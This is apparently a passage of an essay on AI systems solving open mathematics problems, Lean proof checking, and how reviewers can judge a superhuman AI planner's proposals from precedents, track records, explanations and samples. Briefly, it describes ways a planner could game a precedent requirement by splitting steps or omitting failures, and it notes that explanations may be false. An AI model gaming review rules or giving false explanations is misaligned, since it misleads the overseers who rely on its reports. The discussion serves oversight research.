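W. T. Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance result, first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős right. In his remarks in Alon and colleagues, he describes spending an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, then feeling relieved the next morning. He reasoned that a machine might stumble on a counterexample by trying many things, but a proof would have needed a major new idea. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had solved a closely related problem with surprising tools from elsewhere.

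Gowers sketches a way to measure the difference by counting the yes-or-no hints an expert would need to complete a proof. If the expert needs k hints and then t units of work, a searcher without hints faces a difficulty of about 2^k + t, because there are 2^k possible sequences to try. Ten hints mean 1,024 sequences, and thirty mean about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that the list for Guth and Katz's proof would be much longer.

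On this measure, a system that tries paths a thousand times as fast as a person is only about ten hints ahead. Familiarity with every field also helps, by shortening the list of paths to try. For example, the model didn't need the hint about the endless series of number systems that an expert unfamiliar with them would need.

Gowers did not expect the comfort to last, and later results support his view. Neither the Riemann proof nor the proofs that VP and VNP differ are counterexamples. Anthropic and OpenAI published the VP and VNP proofs within hours of each other in November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that these proofs settle a 1979 conjecture by showing that a particular calculation on a table of numbers can never be done quickly as the table grows.

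*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), an analysis posted to the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months during the wave of AI results, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI does not seem to specialise in counterexamples. This is little evidence either way on whether AI's ideas are new, though, because a proof can rely on known methods just as easily as a counterexample can.

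Counts of solved problems also reveal little about failures. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions to ten open problems in August would have cost about $2,000 at its commercial prices. An Understanding AI article on those results includes a guess that OpenAI's model had succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. Daniel Litt, who also examined the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous results had come from running AI through entire lists of problems and keeping the ones it solved. This method will mostly find problems that existing techniques can solve, while problems that need a new element remain unsolved and uncounted.

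Even so, a much larger share of problems can be solved without new theory than mathematicians had thought. Litt had regarded it as unusual for a clever argument alone to solve a well-known problem. He suggests that such problems stayed open because researchers had settled on a wrong belief about the answer, or because the answer lay in a field they did not know. Hartog and colleagues saw similar human limits in industrial invention, where it was hard to bring specialists together.

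Mathematicians who agree on these facts still describe them differently. Arul Shankar calls the unit distance proof very "human", and also takes it as evidence that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom credits the AI's superhuman patience and wide knowledge of technical machinery, and regrets that the proof brought no powerful new geometric tools. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the Riemann proof may be mathematics' Move 37. That comparison may support the recombination view, because Move 37 was a familiar type of move that people had undervalued. Shankar and Bloom are probably describing the same originality, which lay in choosing which known methods to combine and persisting long enough to combine them. Epoch AI, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, treats recombining known techniques as legitimate research, and admits that it is often hard to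 tell how far a given solution goes beyond the literature.

### A proof instead of a precedent

A reviewer can accept the Riemann proof without having seen anything like it, because Alpöge and Claude wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which every definition, statement and step is exact. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the steps before it. The check is the same even if the author is careless, dishonest or a machine that nobody understands.

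Rubinstein (2026), a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes one such check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, listed the assumptions the theorems depend on, and rechecked every file with Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel then checked the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems use. There were no errors, and the only assumptions were Lean's three standard axioms. The checks were finished one day after the announcement.

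A precedent is indirect evidence, because the reviewer has to judge whether the earlier case is similar enough. A checked proof directly establishes the statement in question, so it makes no difference whether the method is known or new. Farquhar and colleagues worried that people can't tell good strategies from bad ones outside the area they understand, but people don't have to make that judgment for a proof in Lean, because the software checks it.

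Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to confirm that the theorem checked in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Rubinstein did this by setting out the five main statements and explaining why each is stated correctly. Aletheia's results suggest the risk is real, since 50 of its 63 technically correct answers solved a misread version of the problem. Problem 75 was worse because the flaw was in Erdős's own wording, which the website had copied faithfully.

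Checking a proof does not explain why the theorem is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 hypotheses without proving them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. Mathematicians can wait for the explanation because they already know that the result is correct.

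### Why most plans have no such check

Proofs can be checked because mathematics has a complete list of assumptions, an exact statement of the goal, and rules for getting from one to the other. Some practical work comes close. A programmer can sometimes prove that a piece of software meets a written specification, and anyone can check a Rubik's cube solution by carrying it out. A plan for acting on people or the physical world usually lacks at least two of the three.

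If a planner proposes mass vaccination for a region of a million people, a computer can verify that ten teams each vaccinating 2,000 people a day would finish in 50 days. It can't verify that the teams will reach that rate, that the vaccine will arrive in good condition, or that families will come. The best evidence for the rate is a precedent, since teams in Guinea averaged 2,000 a day. Formal checking removes uncertainty from the reasoning but not from the assumptions, and the reviewer still needs records and tests to check those.

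The goal itself can also be wrong. Suppose the ministry asks for a plan that reaches 95% of the population, and the planner proves, given its assumptions, that its plan will do so. Vaccinators in Central Java did reach 95%, but smallpox kept spreading among the people they had missed. The proof would be correct, but the planner would have solved the wrong problem, as Aletheia did in most of its correct answers. Mathematicians caught those misreadings by asking what Erdős had meant. A ministry may not discover that it set the wrong goal until people keep getting sick after the plan is carried out.

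A fast and reliable check also lets a system try more approaches that are unlikely to work. If an AI tries a hundred such approaches to a conjecture and 99 fail, it loses only some computing time, much as a program can lose games in self-play without harm. This is probably part of why the model kept going with the unit distance construction when Tsimerman did not. A health ministry can't run 99 failed campaigns to find one that works, and its reviewers have no equivalent of a proof checker to tell them whether an unlikely plan will succeed.

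## If every part of a plan is familiar, can a reviewer rely on precedent?

Suppose the recombination view is right, and a superhuman planner mostly combines known methods in new ways. A reviewer usually has no proof to check, but can look up how each step of a plan has fared before. Simple arithmetic shows how useful those records are.

### What clean records prove

A step that has never failed in n uses may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 uses without a failure and about 10% after 30.

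Suppose a plan has ten steps, each used 1,000 times without failure, and the plan fails if any step does. Adding the 0.3% upper limits on each step's failure rate gives a limit of 3% for the whole plan. This is cautious, because if all ten steps really failed 0.3% of the time, the chance of ten clean records would be about one in ten trillion. A calculation that treats the records together lowers the limit to about 0.3%. Many reviewers would accept either figure.

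Both figures assume that each step works as well inside the plan as it did elsewhere. Ten steps form 45 pairs. If nobody has used a particular pair together, n is zero for that pair and the rule puts no limit on how often the combination fails. PCR's false results from stray DNA were a failure of this type.

If the new pairs don't interact, the gap in the records doesn't matter and the limit stays at 3%. But if one new pair in 1,000 clashes badly enough to ruin a plan, the chance that at least one of the 45 pairs does so is about 4%. If one in 100 does, the chance is about 36%. The records of the separate steps would be equally clean in both cases.

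A reviewer could try to estimate the rate of clashes from earlier combinations in the same field, but this takes a lot of data. A hundred earlier pairings without a clash are still consistent with a clash rate as high as 3% per pair, so a plan with 45 pairs of steps could have up to a three-in-four chance of at least one clash. Lowering that limit to 3% for the whole plan would take about 4,500 pairings without a clash, and this doesn't account for problems that appear only when three steps are combined.

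Knowing how the steps work helps more. When Togo delivered bed nets and measles vaccine together, the two had no obvious way to interact chemically, but they shared staff, queues and a delivery day, so a reviewer would have known to look for trouble there. The history of the whole plan also matters. Adding one step to a nine-step campaign that people have already run in full creates only nine new pairs of steps.

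A trial of the whole plan tests every pair and larger group of steps at once. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. Running that many trials is feasible for software but impossible for a national vaccination campaign, where a reviewer may get only one pilot district.

Even a single step's track record applies only under similar conditions, as the uneven results of mass vaccination against smallpox showed. A planner that carries out a familiar step ten times as fast, or across ten times as many people, may also be working under conditions that the step's record doesn't cover.

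### How reviewers treat unfamiliar combinations

New combinations deserve some caution because they can include pairs of parts that no one has tested together. Much of the evidence on whether people are cautious to the right degree comes from research funding, because funders have to judge proposals before anyone knows how they will turn out.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at an American medical school, which they describe in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. This measure captures new combinations of known topics.

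The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, the applicant's publications and the proposal's format. Most of this gap came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

This result is less secure than the random assignment suggests. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals, and the penalty remained when they added more adjustments. But nobody can randomise how novel a proposal is, and they could not rule out that the most novel proposals were less promising.

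The random assignment does support their other main finding, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored about one point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. If so, a panel reviewing a plan that joins several fields may find many faults in each part but have no specialist in how the parts fit together.

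Later studies disagree about novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. They rated a manuscript as more novel the more unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list. The average acceptance rate was 32%. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and also accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional.

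Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a manuscript's novelty by its most unusual combinations and its conventionality by its typical ones, so the same manuscript can score highly on both. The most successful patents in Kim and colleagues' study combined novelty and conventionality in much the same way.

Grant review is a closer comparison than journal review, because someone proposing a plan has no finished results to point to. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding periods of the US National Institutes of Health's standard research grant. They compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth on four measures of risk, including how far researchers had moved away from their earlier work. The riskiest grants were renewed 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points less often. Novelty by itself, however, was associated with higher renewal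 rates.

Reviewers may therefore mind an uncertain outcome more than an unfamiliar idea. But every grant in that study had already been funded once, so it leaves out novel proposals that reviewers rejected at the start. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found no significant association between the novelty of proposals to one foundation and whether they were funded. The paper treats this as support for the view that funders prefer conventional ideas, but the result is equally consistent with indifference to novelty.

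Other studies suggest how a good but unusual plan could lose. Krieger (2022) reports that evaluators at a large drug company marked down projects that they had scored high on some attributes and low on others, so ideas with high risk and high reward tended to lose to safer ones. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, showed 369 reviewers other people's scores for the same proposals. Reviewers lowered their scores after seeing harsher ones more than they raised them after seeing kinder ones, so one sceptic on a panel may have more influence than one enthusiast.

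Expert review can still be useful. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), which draws on 52 published experiments, concludes that reviewers are more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. That favours asking reviewers of a superhuman planner's proposals to look for disqualifying faults instead of choosing the best plan, though they will still find only the faults they know how to recognise.

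### When people follow a machine's strategy

A good plan achieves little if the people who have to carry it out ignore it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models this problem in an organisation with three linked decisions and a manager responsible for each. A decision earns money if it suits the outside world, and more if it fits the other decisions, as small-batch production fits a luxury brand.

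A strategist, either a person or an AI, recommends a choice. If the strategist has formal control, the manager must carry it out. Otherwise the manager follows the recommendation with a probability that Gans calls agreement, written ρ, and relies on their own judgement the rest of the time. If the strategist is right with probability s and the manager with probability m, the chance of a right decision is

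ρs + (1 − ρ)m

Gans illustrates the model with two decisions. In a supply chain decision, the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%. Agreement is 0.85 because the AI can show managers its analysis of past data. The formula gives 88.5% accuracy when the manager keeps formal control, so giving that control to the AI would add only 1.5 percentage points. In a decision about entering a new market, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, but agreement is only 0.4. The formula gives 64% accuracy, so giving the AI formal control would add six points.

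The benefit of giving the machine control therefore shrinks as people come to believe its advice, and is small once they do. Managers' choices also fit together better when they agree, so an organisation that ignores good advice may lose the benefits of coordination too.

Gans invented the numbers and calls the paper a thought experiment. It assumes that AI does best where data are plentiful and people do best where decisions need judgement, a contrast that Gans admits comes from stereotypes. Opus 5.5's success at choosing experiments suggests that this contrast is out of date in some areas.

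For a reviewer, the more important limit is that agreement measures whether people follow advice, not whether the advice is right. Suppose managers learn to trust an AI on supply chains, then follow it just as readily on a new combination of familiar parts, where it is right only half the time. If agreement stays at 0.85 and the managers would be right 80% of the time alone, their chance of deciding correctly falls to about 55%. A plan made of familiar parts could easily lead to this mistake, because it resembles the plans on which the AI earned their trust.

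A planner's record can partly replace the missing precedent. If a planner has produced 300 new combinations and none has failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, even if nobody can explain why the plans worked. This holds only if the next plan is about as difficult as the earlier ones and the planner is still pursuing the same goal. A record of new combinations is much better evidence than a record of known plans.

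In *AI as strategist*, a magazine summary of the paper, Gans suggests that an AI could earn credibility by explaining its analysis step by step, keeping records of its successes and failures, and having people turn its conclusions into stories that suit different audiences. The first two can give a reviewer evidence to check, but a good story may win more agreement without making the plan any more likely to work.

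### Requiring precedents

A reviewing body could require the planner to cite a precedent for every step, which an AI could do with little effort. The rule would help reviewers find known failures and expose ideas borrowed without credit, such as those Gupta and Pruthi found in AI-written research documents.

Precedents for all ten steps do not cover the 45 pairs of steps. The rule would work better if the planner also had to list which pairs people had used together and explain why the steps in each of the other pairs should not interfere. At ten minutes for each step and each pair, a reviewer would need more than nine hours to check one plan.

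A planner could also satisfy the rule without providing much evidence. It could divide an untested procedure into smaller steps until each one had a precedent, or cite the successes and leave out the failures. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to fix the size of a step in advance and ask someone independent to search for bad outcomes.

Requiring favourable precedents does the most harm when the best plan is one the profession already knew and rejected, because the record then includes its reasons for rejecting it. In 1967 a planner could have supported ring vaccination against smallpox by citing Leicester and Tripolitania, but AlphaGo's stones on the second line had no such support, so a reviewer who required favourable precedents would have refused them.

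One remedy is to let the planner cite an unfavourable precedent and explain why it doesn't apply. Another is to follow the FDA, which gives devices without a predicate a slower route that requires more evidence, instead of rejecting them. Both keep revalued options available but cause delay.

### Requiring an explanation

A reviewing body could instead set a minimum standard of explanation. For example, it might require that an expert in the field, after reading the planner's account, can state why the plan should work, what would make it fail, and what early signs of failure to look for. Go and chess professionals learned many of the machines' ideas by studying them, so this rule would probably exclude fewer good plans than a ban on every plan that experts don't recognise at first sight.

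It would still exclude some, such as the longest endgame wins. KataGo's main developer doubts that anyone could really explain even Move 37 in words.

The explanation may also be false, as Hill and Blair warn. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for predictions. If the explanation is that a campaign will work because patients are easy to find, the planner should be able to predict how many the first search will find, and the reviewer can compare that number with the result.

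Explanation works very well for some revalued options. For ring vaccination, facts that a sceptic could check answered the experts' objection directly, and a list of precedents might not have. An explanation helps much less when the planner's advantage is that it estimates many small effects more accurately, as with Move 37. Such a plan could fail both rules and still be the best available, and only a trial would show that it was.

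| Kind of novelty | If every step needs a precedent | If the plan needs an adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Known plan | Passes, with a record of the whole plan | Passes easily |
| New combination | Passes, even if no one has tested the pairs | Passes if it divides into stages that people can follow |
| Revalued option | Often fails, because the record includes its rejection | Passes if the planner can answer the old objection |
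| New element | Fails until someone has tested it | Passes if people can grasp the principle, as with the bifurcated needle |

Applying both rules would catch more bad plans than applying either alone, but it would also reject more good ones. Using both makes most sense where a failure would be damaging and hard to reverse. If a plan is cheap and easy to abandon, a small trial would often take less time than assembling precedents.

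### More plans than anyone can read

A reviewer who could judge any single plan may still have too many to review. At half an hour each, one specialist would need 20 working weeks to read the 1,601 mostly familiar methods that Chen and colleagues' alignment agents proposed.

Heavy workloads also seem to change what reviewers approve. Grohsjean and Salter studied how a professional service firm chose research and development projects, and argue that panels favour intermediate novelty and that a high workload makes them less receptive to new ideas. The business school ESMT Berlin's account of this work mentions a panel that had to assess more than 60 proposals in one meeting, which would leave less than eight minutes for each even in an eight-hour session. Panels with that many proposals were less likely to fund the most novel projects, probably because new ideas take longer to assess.

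An overloaded reviewer of AI plans might therefore reject a good revalued option because the argument for it takes an hour to follow, or approve a new combination at a glance because every step looks familiar. The second mistake may be more dangerous, since a quick reading is most likely to miss the untested pairs of steps.

Reading a random sample would save time, but it could miss rare faults. Suppose a planner produces 10,000 plans, and reviewers study 300 chosen at random and find no serious fault. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the plans, or 100, are seriously faulty. Automatic screening could help find any faulty plans, but reviewers would first have to test the system on plans with known outcomes, much as Liu and colleagues tested novelty checks.

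Fast planning causes a separate problem, because precedents accumulate only as fast as results come in. If a planner revised its bed-net campaign every week through a five-month malaria season, it would produce about 20 versions before anyone knew how well the first had worked, leaving the reviewer with many similar plans and no outcomes. Requiring the planner to wait for results would provide that evidence but lose much of the benefit of planning quickly.

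Approved plans can also interfere with one another. If a ministry approves 100 plans for the same region, there are 4,950 pairs that could conflict. For example, three sensible campaigns may all need the same vaccinators in the same week. Reviewers who read each plan separately would miss this, even if every plan looked familiar.
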